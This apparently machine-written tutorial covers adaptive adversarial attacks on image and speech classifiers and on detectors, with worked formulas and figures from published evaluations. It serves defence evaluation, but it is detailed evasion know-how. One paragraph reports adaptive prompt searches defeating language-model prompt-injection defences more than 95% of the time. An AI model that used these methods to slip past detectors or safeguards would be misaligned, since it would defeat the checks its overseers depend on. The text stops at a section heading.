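# Adaptive attacks on input-transformation and ensemble defences: optimising one perturbation against many configurations and a non-differentiable detector

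## Adversarial examples, the defences in question and the basic attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or an output of that person's choosing. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph as a dog when people still see a cat. A speech recogniser may transcribe a command that nobody spoke from a recording that still sounds like the original sentence. Researchers have proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken a large share of them. Inadequate testing is much of the problem, because a defence can stop every attack its designers tried and still fail against the first attack designed specifically for it. Such an attack, called an adaptive attack, has become the standard test of a defence, but it is easy to run badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example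 Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although the designers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

An adversarial example for a classifier $f$ is an input $x'$ that lies close to a natural input $x$ with true label $y$, but that $f$ misclassifies. An untargeted attack needs only $f(x') \neq y$, while a targeted attack needs $f(x') = t$ for a label $t \neq y$ that the attacker chose in advance. A targeted success is also an untargeted success, which is why papers that propose attacks usually report targeted results and papers that propose defences usually report untargeted ones. Attacks on speech recognisers nearly always target a chosen phrase, because an untargeted attack tends to produce a misspelling that is of little use to the attacker. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the example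 of "sentense" for "sentence".

A norm of the perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ measures how close the adversarial input $x'$ is to the original $x$. The L2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary Euclidean length, and it can stay small when the attacker makes many tiny changes. The L-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel value or audio sample. The distortion bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation in the stated norm, so $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$. An L-infinity bound of 8/255 on images with values between 0 and 1, a common setting for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 steps. No norm matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, so a bound is a convention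 that makes results comparable.

For audio, Carlini and Wagner measure the peak of the perturbation in decibels relative to the peak of the recording. Their attack on DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, made it transcribe the chosen phrase every time, with a mean distortion of −31 dB. At that level, the perturbation's peak amplitude is about 3% of the recording's.

An evaluation should also state what the attacker knows. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines the white-box setting as one where the adversary knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute the gradient of any internal or output value. This setting also assumes that the adversary knows the defence. The reasoning comes from cryptography. Designs leak, so an evaluator should measure how strong a system remains once its design is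 known. Nasr and colleagues extend this reasoning to computing power, arguing that a defence offers no real computational security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, since anyone can rent the cluster.

### Three kinds of defence

One family of defences alters the input before the model sees it. This is meant to remove a small perturbation while keeping the content of the picture recognisable. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried storing colours with fewer bits, JPEG compression, a smoothing method called total variance minimisation, and quilting, which rebuilds the picture out of small patches. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by an adversary with partial knowledge and 90% by an adversary without access to the model's internals. They attributed its strength to steps that have no usable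 gradient and to randomness. Attackers have since developed standard methods for overcoming both. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces those steps with a differentiable approximation when computing the gradient, and expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over random draws.

Other defences combine the predictions of several models. The defence in *Strength in Numbers* (2018) averages the probabilities that its models assign to each class and returns the class with the highest average. An alternative is to take a majority vote. In both cases, the designer hopes that a perturbation that fools one model will not fool the others.

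A detector accepts or rejects an input without trying to correct the classifier's answer. Feature squeezing (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) is a clear example. It runs one classifier on the original image and on "squeezed" copies, such as one with coarser colours and one smoothed by a median filter, and rejects the image if the outputs differ by more than a threshold. In the three-branch version, the score is the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between any two of the three probability vectors. If the classifier gives cat 0.9 and dog 0.1 on one copy, and cat 0.2 and dog 0.8 on another, the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2. Some speech detectors also compare outputs. WaveGuard (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) compares the transcripts of a recording before and after an audio transformation, and the temporal dependency detector compares the transcript of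 the first part of a recording with the matching part of the full transcript.

A detector that compares outputs gives the attacker more conditions to meet. If a defence only applies a transformation $g$ and classifies the result, the attacker just needs $f(g(x')) = t$. The output of $f$ on the untransformed $x'$ is irrelevant because the defence never computes it. Averaging several models also leaves only one output that matters. If a detector compares $f(x')$ with $f(g(x'))$, the attacker must find a single $\delta$ within the distortion bound that makes $f(x') = t$ and keeps $f(g(x'))$ near $f(x')$. Each further squeezer adds a condition that the same $\delta$ must meet.

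Either condition is easy to meet alone, since an untouched recording passes the detector and an ordinary adversarial example fools the recogniser. Meeting both can be harder because the conditions may conflict. Rounding removes a perturbation confined to the finest colour steps, while one large enough to survive rounding uses more of the allowed distortion. The extra distortion needed varies a good deal between transformations. On MNIST handwritten digits, He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, needed a mean L2 distortion of 1.38 to fool the undefended classifier and 3.86 when the image was first rounded to a single bit. With a 3×3 median filter instead of rounding, they needed 1.29, slightly less than with no defence.

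### Projected gradient descent

Both basic attacks use a loss that measures how well a candidate $x'$ is doing. They follow the gradient of this loss with respect to the input while keeping the model's weights fixed. The default loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which grows as $p_y$, the probability the model gives to the true label, falls.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) fixes the distortion bound and maximises the loss inside it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. For the L-infinity norm each step is

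$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big).$$

The attack picks a random starting point within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any pixel outside the allowed range to the nearest edge of that range. For example, if a pixel starts at its original value of 0.500, with a bound of 0.031 and a step size of 0.020, one step up takes it to 0.520. A second takes it to 0.540, and the projection returns it to 0.531. The attack repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps, often from several random starts. A targeted attack lowers the loss on the target $t$ instead of raising the loss on $y$.

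A gradient method can stop at a poor local maximum, so its result may depend on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD 100,000 times around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The attack ended at many different points, but the final loss values clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that resists PGD resists any attack that uses only gradients. They allowed that much better, isolated maxima could exist where gradient methods seldom reach. The conjecture concerns standard networks with informative gradients, a condition that many defences violate.

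Step size matters even on standard networks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so an attack with a thousand steps may be no stronger than one with fifty. Their variant of projected gradient descent starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.

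### The Carlini-Wagner attack and the margin loss

PGD takes a bound as given and reports whether it found an adversarial example inside. The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Stated literally, the task is to minimise $\|\delta\|$ subject to $f(x+\delta) = t$. Gradient descent cannot use that constraint, because a label flips all at once and offers no slope on the way. So they choose a function $\ell$ that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and move it into the objective:

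$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta).$$

The weight $c$ balances the two terms. If $c$ is too small, $\delta$ stays tiny and the label never changes, while too large a $c$ produces a needlessly large perturbation. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1; above 1 it always succeeded, but distortion grew with $c$. The attack therefore searches over $c$. It runs gradient descent to the end with one value, checks the label, then tries a smaller $c$ after a success or a larger one after a failure. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each, when they compared loss functions. In 70% of cases, the smallest $c$ that succeeded gave a distortion within 5% of the best achievable with any $c$, and in 98% of cases it was within 30%.

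What remains is the choice of $\ell$. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logit $Z(x)_i$, and a function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The margin loss works on the logits:

$$\ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Suppose the logits are 9 for cat, 4 for dog (the target) and lower for every other class. The loss is then 5, and it reaches zero when dog's logit equals cat's. With $\kappa = 0$ the loss can't fall any further, so after that the optimiser can improve the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. A positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until dog's logit exceeds the next highest by $\kappa$, which gives a more confident error. For an untargeted attack, the loss compares the highest logit among the wrong classes with that of the true class.

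Cross-entropy has two weaknesses that this avoids. Its gradient, which Croce and Hein write out, is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

with $z_i$ for the logits. When the model is very sure of the right answer, $p_y$ is almost 1 and every other $p_i$ almost 0, so every term nearly vanishes. With two classes and a logit lead of 20, the factor in front of each term is about two billionths. The gradient of the margin loss is a plain difference of logit gradients with no such factor. A defence can exploit the weakness without anyone intending it: multiplying all logits by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged and flattens the cross-entropy gradient. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model on which the gradient was zero for almost every pixel, and PGD did much better after they simply divided the logits by a constant. This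 is a case of gradient masking, where gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist.

The other weakness is that a weight $c$ large enough to start the attack is far too large later on, because the cross-entropy gradient grows along the way. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ near the adversarial one, a roughly 500,000-fold increase.

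The measured effect of the choice of loss varies between studies. Carlini and Wagner say the best and worst losses differ by a factor of three, and name cross-entropy the worst. Their MNIST table shows a smaller gap for cross-entropy. With randomly chosen targets and the projected version of the attack, mean distortion was 4.11 for cross-entropy and 3.41 for the logit margin, and both always succeeded. The margin computed on probabilities did worse, succeeding only 74% of the time under the same settings. Croce and Hein compared losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. PGD with momentum reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with cross-entropy and to 50.42% with the margin loss, which made the margin loss the stronger attack. On models trained for the L2 norm, the difference was very small. The margin loss also depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling can mask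 its gradient too. Evaluators therefore have good reason to try more than one loss.

### From waveform to text

A speech recogniser produces text, whereas an image classifier chooses from a short list of labels. Carlini and Wagner describe the stages of this process for DeepSpeech. The input is a waveform of 16,000 samples per second, each a signed 16-bit value. A preprocessing step cuts it into 50 frames per second and converts each frame into frequency features. For every frame, a neural network then outputs a probability distribution over the letters a to z, the space, and a special "blank" symbol. Decoding turns this sequence of distributions into a string.

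The rule that converts frames to text merges identical neighbours, then deletes the blanks. For example, the six frames a, a, b, blank, blank, b become "abb". Without the blank, a recogniser could never output a double letter, because the rule would merge the two letters into one.

A sequence of one symbol per frame that reduces to a given text is an alignment of that text. The model takes the probability of an alignment to be the product of its per-frame probabilities, which amounts to assuming that each frame's symbol is independent of the symbols before it; *Graph Connectionist Temporal Classification for Phoneme Recognition* (2025) marks this step as an approximation. Many alignments give the same text, so the probability of a text $p$ is a sum over all of them, and the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

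$$\text{CTC-loss}(x, p) = -\log \sum_{\pi \text{ reduces to } p}\; \prod_i y^i_{\pi_i},$$

where $y^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability that frame $i$ assigns to the symbol $\pi_i$. A clip of two frames is enough to see it work. Let each frame give the letter "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | "a" |
| a | blank | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | "a" |
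| blank | a | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | "a" |
| blank | blank | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | empty |

The text "a" has probability 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64 and a CTC loss of $-\ln 0.64 \approx 0.45$. The empty text has probability 0.36 and a loss of about 1.02. The text "aa" has zero probability and infinite loss here, because it needs a blank between its letters and so at least three frames. Real clips have too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes the sum efficiently, and the result is differentiable with respect to the waveform.

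Decoding is not differentiable, and it can disagree with the loss. Finding the most probable text exactly takes too much computation, so recognisers approximate. Greedy decoding takes the most likely symbol in each frame and reduces the result, while beam search tracks several promising candidates and keeps the best text. In the two-frame clip, the blank is the most likely symbol in both frames, so a greedy decoder outputs nothing, even though the text "a" is much more probable than the empty text. If a text's CTC loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, its probability is above one half and no other text can be more probable, so an exact decoder would always return it, but a greedy decoder might not. *Analyzing the Importance of Blank for CTC-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that models trained with CTC put most of the probability mass across frames on the blank. The greedy transcript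 therefore depends on the minority of frames in which a letter is the most likely symbol.

CTC is also inefficient as an attack loss. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", minimising the CTC loss keeps making the A more like an A, although the attacker only needs to change the last letter. Carlini and Wagner therefore found a first adversarial example with the CTC loss, froze its alignment, and then applied a margin loss frame by frame. This reduced mean distortion from −31 dB to −38 dB, but the new examples were reliable only against a greedy decoder. Beam search often produced something close to the target phrase but not identical to it.

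### Scoring a detector

A speech detector that compares transcripts needs a distance between strings. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The character error rate (CER) divides this distance by a length, but the choice of length varies. Hussain and colleagues divide by the length of the longer string, which keeps the rate between 0 and 1. "Test sentence" and "test sentense" differ by one substitution in 13 characters, so their CER is 1/13, about 0.08. Tramèr and colleagues found that the temporal dependency detector's code leaves out spaces when it computes the edit distance, which would make the same rate 1/12 and so shift the score relative to a fixed threshold.

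A detector rejects every input whose score exceeds its threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it rejects. Suppose three harmless recordings score 0.0, 0.1 and 0.3, and three adversarial ones score 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.25 gives a true positive rate of 2/3 and a false positive rate of 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises the true positive rate to 1 and leaves the false positive rate unchanged. Lowering it further to 0.05 raises the false positive rate to 2/3, because the detector also rejects a second harmless recording.

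The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the detector's performance in one number. AUC equals the chance that a randomly drawn adversarial input scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. In the example, the adversarial input scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. WaveGuard's five transformations had AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00 against four published attacks.

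A detector's AUC is measured on a particular set of adversarial inputs, and it can be completely different for inputs produced by another attack.

### Static and adaptive attacks

He and colleagues distinguish attackers by what they know about the defence. A static adversary uses existing methods without tailoring them to any defence, while an adaptive adversary knows which defence is in place and adjusts the attack to it. WaveGuard's scores above come from static attacks. So do the detection rates that Xu and colleagues report for feature squeezing, which are 98% on MNIST and 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a successful adaptive attack.

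A detector can perform very differently against attacks that ignore it and attacks that target it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) attacks ten detection methods, one of which retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs. On MNIST, the retrained network detected 98.5% of adversarial examples made against the original, undefended network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack on the retrained network, so the attack also had to avoid the extra class. It succeeded every time, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

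A static attack searches for an input that makes the undefended model give the wrong output, and stops when it finds one. Its loss doesn't reward inputs that also survive a squeezer or produce matching transcripts, so it finds such inputs only by chance. A high detection rate against a static attack therefore shows only that inputs chosen without regard to the detector usually fail its check. The defence is secure only if no input within the distortion bound meets all these conditions together, and a static attack doesn't search for one that does.

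A defence that fails a static test also fails against an adaptive attacker, who could always run the same attack. Tramèr and colleagues therefore keep static attacks as a sanity check and recommend moving the results to an appendix.

Designers of language-model defences still rely on basic attacks to test them, as designers of image defences did. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve recent defences for language models. The designers had mostly tested these with fixed sets of known attack prompts or generic optimisers with small budgets, and had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences mark or repeat the trusted part of a prompt so that the model keeps to the user's task. As little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks succeeded against them, but a search that adapted its prompts to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

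## Turning the defence into a loss function

An adaptive attack begins with a list of conditions that the adversarial input must meet. For a classifier $f$ with a detector, let $D(x')$ be the detector's score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts when $D(x')$ is negative. A targeted attack needs a single input with

$$f(x') = t, \qquad D(x') < 0, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon.$$

The attacker then needs a loss for each condition. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), for example, uses cross-entropy for the classifier's label and binary cross-entropy, its two-class version, for the detector's output.

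Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why a detector makes the search harder. Without a detector, the distortion bound is the only constraint, and PGD enforces it by projection. A detector adds a second condition that, like the classifier's, usually depends on a neural network. Whether the attacker optimises the classifier's loss or the detector's, the other's condition remains as a constraint with no simple projection.

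### What each kind of defence demands

Some defences accept an input only if every component accepts it. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner attacked in 2017 runs a chain of classifiers on different layers of the network and rejects the image if any of them flags it. An attack must therefore satisfy every condition, but a plain sum of losses can be low while one condition is still unmet. If the margin loss is −10 on one model and 1 on another, the sum is −9, although the second model still doesn't output the target. Raising negative terms to zero before adding gives 1, and this sum reaches zero only when both models output the target.

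With a majority vote, the attacker can ignore some members, but counting votes gives no gradient, so the attack needs its own losses. Suppose instead that the defence averages its members' probabilities, and that three models in a two-class problem assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4 to the target class. The mean is 0.57, so the defence returns the target, although a majority vote would not. An average is also differentiable whenever its members are, so the attacker can treat the whole ensemble as one network. Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, averages the logits over blends of the input with several other images.

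Other defences draw one configuration at random. ME-Net deletes random pixels, reconstructs the picture and classifies that one reconstruction. An attack therefore succeeds with some probability, so the evaluator has to state how many attempts the attacker gets. Tramèr and colleagues found a generative classifier so noisy that it mislabelled unmodified test images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5% per attempt, submitting the same unmodified image 20 times gives a 64% chance of at least one error. An attacker with a single attempt needs a perturbation that works for most draws.

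### Adding the detector to the loss

For each of the ten detectors in their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner looked for a function whose minimum fools the classifier and evades the detector. The direct way is to add a penalty for being detected. They did this for a detector based on kernel density estimation (KDE), which measures how close an image's features in the last hidden layer lie to those of training images with the same label, and rejects images that lie far from them. Their objective was

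$$\text{minimise}\quad \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_2(x')\big), \qquad \ell_2(x') = \max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the margin loss and $m$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The penalty disappears once the adversarial image scores as more typical than half the training set. The attack ran in two phases so that each could use its own $c$. It first found an ordinary adversarial example, then modified it until the detector accepted it. On MNIST it evaded the detector at a mean L2 distortion of 3.81, which people can begin to notice, compared with 2.05 when there was no detector. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even against ordinary adversarial images, 80% of which it scored as more typical than the originals.

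Another construction merges the detector into the classifier. One defence in the study trains a separate network whose logit $Z_D$ is positive for suspicious images. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an extra class alongside the $N$ real ones and gave it the logit

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j.$$

Suppose the largest real logit is 9, for cat. If $Z_D = 0.5$, the extra class gets a logit of 13.5 and wins. If $Z_D = -0.5$, it gets 4.5 and cat wins. The construction relies on the largest real logit being positive. An ordinary targeted attack on the combined function therefore has to evade the detector as well. This attack always succeeded on MNIST, at a mean distortion of 2.31. Because the formula is close to linear in the logits, it avoids a problem with cross-entropy, where no single constant $c$ suits the whole search.

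That problem arose with the dropout detector, which runs the classifier many times with random units switched off and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner put this variance into the extra-class formula, the defence still detected 60% of the adversarial examples. They attributed this to the variance being computed from probabilities instead of logits, which meant no good $c$ existed. They then removed the variance from the loss and instead summed the margin losses for one target label over several fixed random versions of the network. If every sampled version outputs the target, a new one very probably will too, and the variance is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

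An evaluator who tried only the first loss would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. The detector still had some effect, as mean distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST and fivefold on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 changes remained imperceptible. Five of the ten defences added no robustness, and Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

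### When one weight does not suit both terms

The general form of these attacks is a weighted sum, $\ell(x') + \lambda D(x')$, and much depends on $\lambda$. A perturbation with only two coordinates is enough to show why. Suppose that

$$\ell = 4.2 + \delta_1 + 2\delta_2, \qquad D = -0.5 + \delta_1 - \delta_2,$$

and that the attacker needs both to be negative. At the start, $\delta = (0,0)$, so the detector accepts the input but the label is wrong for the attacker. The gradients are $a = (1,2)$ for the classifier loss and $b = (1,-1)$ for the detector. Their inner product is −1, so they conflict: a step that follows either gradient downhill increases the other quantity.

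The weighted sum has the gradient $(1+\lambda,\, 2-\lambda)$. A step of size $s$ against it changes $\ell$ by $-s(5-\lambda)$ and $D$ by $s(1-2\lambda)$. Both fall only if $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the label changes only after $D$ has risen above zero, so the detector rejects the result. With $\lambda = 10$, the classifier loss rises and the label never changes. The usable range also depends on the scale of the detector's output. If its scores were a hundred times larger, the range would be 0.005 to 0.05, and a natural choice such as $\lambda = 1$ would fail.

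In a real network both gradients change as the input moves, so the usable range of $\lambda$ changes too. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that $\lambda$ must suit both the start and the end of the search, and that in the worst case no single value does. They call the typical result perturbation waste, in which the attack pushes one condition far past the point where it holds while the other still fails. This uses up distortion that could have gone towards satisfying the failing condition.

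Detector designers have kept using weighted sums. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) attacks its own detector with one and sweeps the detector's weight over a range of values. This guards against a badly chosen constant, but doesn't help when the weight has to change during the search. *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023) describes an alternative that needs no weight and follows the classifier's gradient on odd-numbered steps and the detector's on even-numbered ones. Each condition therefore gets half the steps, even when only one is unmet.

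### Selective and orthogonal gradient descent

Bryniarski and colleagues' selective gradient descent checks the label at each iteration to choose which loss to improve. If $f(x') \neq t$, the attack takes a step on the classifier loss alone; otherwise, it takes a step on the detector's score alone. It therefore never takes a step to satisfy a condition that already holds while the other fails.

When the gradients conflict, though, each step can undo the one before. Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes from the chosen gradient the part that lies along the other:

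$$\text{direction} = \begin{cases} a - \dfrac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\, b & \text{if } f(x') \neq t,\\[2ex] b - \dfrac{a\cdot b}{a\cdot a}\, a & \text{if } f(x') = t. \end{cases}$$

Each iteration computes both gradients, uses the label to choose the case, and subtracts from one gradient its component along the other. It then steps against the remaining gradient and projects the result back inside the distortion bound. In the example, $a \cdot b = -1$ and $b \cdot b = 2$, so the remaining gradient is $(1,2) + 0.5\,(1,-1) = (1.5,\,1.5)$. With a step size of 1 and a bound loose enough that projection changes nothing, the two methods proceed as follows.

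| Method | Step | $\delta$ | $\ell$ | $D$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 1, on $\ell$ | (−1, −2) | −0.8 | 0.5 | target label, rejected |
| Selective | 2, on $D$ | (−2, −1) | 0.2 | −1.5 | accepted, target label lost |
| Selective | 3, on $\ell$ | (−3, −3) | −4.8 | −0.5 | target label, accepted |
| Orthogonal | 1, on $\ell$ | (−1.5, −1.5) | −0.3 | −0.5 | target label, accepted |

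The orthogonal step succeeds at once, with half the final perturbation. It has the same direction as the weighted sum with $\lambda = 0.5$, the value at which $D$ stays constant. In effect, the method recomputes the weight from the current gradients at every step. On curved losses, $D$ stays constant only approximately, and only for small steps. If the gradients are exactly opposite, the subtraction gives zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

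Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The honeypot defence trains the classifier with planted patterns, so that attacks tend to produce activations the detector can recognise. Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network on the classifier's internal activations. The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a copy that works on a wavelet transform of the image. The steganalysis detector looks for unusual statistics in the differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that produced the target label and passed the detector, with the detection threshold set for 5% false positives and an L-infinity bound of 0.01 on the perturbation.

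| Detector | Designers' own evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

At the more usual bound of 0.031, about 8/255, each method succeeded at least 99.6% of the time on every detector it was run against. For the steganalysis defence, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original ensemble with a small neural network trained on the same pixel statistics, so the result is better evidence against those statistics than against the published detector. The designers' figures come from their own attacks, not from a carefully tuned weighted sum, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the new update rules.

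On Dense Layer Analysis, the simpler selective method did more than twice as well as the projection method. This may be because projection removes the shared part of the gradients even when they agree and that part would have helped with both conditions. An evaluator has good reason to run both methods, and Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying theirs to a new defence without checking that it fits.

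### Testing whether a loss is consistent

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if better values always mean a stronger attack. No optimiser can make up for an inconsistent loss, because even its best possible value may belong to a failed attack. A consistent loss can still be hard to optimise. For example, a function that equals 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 otherwise is consistent, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it.

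The evaluator can check for this on paper by assuming a perfect optimiser and looking for a point where the loss is optimal but the defence still holds. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defence by Yin and colleagues, is a useful example because its designers had tested it carefully. It has one detector $h_i$ for each class, trained on adversarial examples to give high scores to images of its own class and low scores to perturbed images of other classes. The defence has two versions. The generative classifier returns the class whose detector scores highest, and rejects the image if that score is below a threshold. The integrated classifier takes its label from an ordinary network and then applies only the detector for that label.

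The designers attacked the generative classifier by maximising $\max_{i \neq y} h_i(x')$, the highest score among the wrong classes. This loss can keep rising without changing the label. Suppose the detectors score an image of a cat at 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck. If a perturbation adds 5 to every score, the loss rises from 1 to 6, but cat still has the highest score, at 9.

For the integrated classifier, the designers first fooled the ordinary network and then maximised the same quantity. But the defence uses only the detector for the class the network predicts. If the network classifies an image as a dog and the attack raises the truck detector's score, the loss improves but the dog detector still rejects the image.

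Tramèr and colleagues considered raising the score of whichever detector matched the current label. They decided against it, because the attack would lose its progress each time the label switched from one wrong class to another. They fixed a target $t$ instead and maximised

$$L(x', t) = \begin{cases} z_t - \max_{i \neq t} z_i & \text{while this margin is below } \kappa,\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

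where the $z_i$ are the ordinary network's logits and $\kappa$ is a small positive constant that keeps the label from flipping back. The attack stops increasing the network's confidence once the margin reaches $\kappa$, since the defence takes no account of that confidence. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 and kept the best result. At a 5% false positive rate, this cut the integrated classifier's robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A similar targeted loss cut the generative classifier's from 55% to 37%, which is lower than standard adversarial training achieves without any detectors.

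This loss jumps when it switches between its two cases, so comparing losses is an unreliable way to choose the best candidate. Running the complete defence on each candidate and keeping those that pass is safer. The example also shows why targeted losses are often easier to write, even when the evaluator would accept any error. An untargeted loss has to make some wrong class win and that class's detector accept, but the highest-scoring wrong class can change at every step. If the target is dog, the loss uses the same two quantities throughout, one for whether dog wins and one for whether the dog detector accepts.

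### Imitating a clean input

A detector's score may be expensive to differentiate, or may have no gradient at all. The attacker can sometimes avoid it by imitating an input that the detector already accepts. Suppose the defence computes features $\Phi(x)$ and derives both its label and its detection score from them. If the attacker finds an $x'$ with $\Phi(x') = \Phi(x_t)$, where $x_t$ is a clean image of another class, the defence must treat the two alike. This holds however complicated the later stages are. The loss is simply

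$$\|\Phi(x') - \Phi(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

and its gradient passes only through $\Phi$. When the features are the logits, the method is called logit matching.

Tramèr and colleagues used logit matching against *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 defence by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann that adds random noise to the image and checks how far the logits move. For the predicted class $y$ and each other class $i$, the detection score is the sum of two parts:

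$$s_1 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\big[z(x+\text{noise})_i - z(x+\text{noise})_y\big], \qquad s_2 = z(x)_y - z(x)_i.$$

The part $s_2$ is the lead of the predicted class on the image itself, and $s_1$ is minus its average lead under noise. Suppose a clean image has a lead of 10, which noise reduces to 9, for a score of $10 - 9 = 1$. PGD maximises confidence and might produce a lead of 40 that noise reduces to 25, for a score of 15. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just past the decision boundary, so its lead might be only 0.1, and noise might put the original class ahead by 6, for a score of 6.1. Both attacks score well above the clean image, PGD because its lead is unusually large and Carlini-Wagner because noise reverses its small lead. The designers had also combined PGD with averaging over the noise, which lowers $s_1$ but leaves $s_2$ abnormally large.

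To evade detection, an input must therefore match an ordinary image in both confidence and resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to match the logits of a clean image from another class. On CIFAR-10, with a bound of 8/255, this always fooled the classifier. The defence detected 17% of the attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten sources, against a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. Some detections remained because matching the logits of $x'$ doesn't control the logits of its noisy copies. When the attack also averaged the matching loss over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the detector's false positive rate. Averaging over noise had achieved little in the designers' attack because they averaged the wrong loss.

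Features from an earlier layer can serve the same purpose. The generative classifier that mislabelled clean images also has a detector, which rejects images with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues first tried to minimise the detector's score directly, but this was slow and failed. The CIFAR-10 version takes its input from a pre-trained feature extractor, so they perturbed each image to make the extractor's output match its output on a clean image of another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

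Matching the logits of a clean image is a stricter goal than the attack needs, since many inputs that match no particular clean image would also pass. A failed match is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Tramèr and colleagues expect logit matching to work poorly on classifiers trained on adversarial examples, because earlier work found it hard to steer the logits of such models towards those of another class.

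### Aiming for a confident target, then backing off

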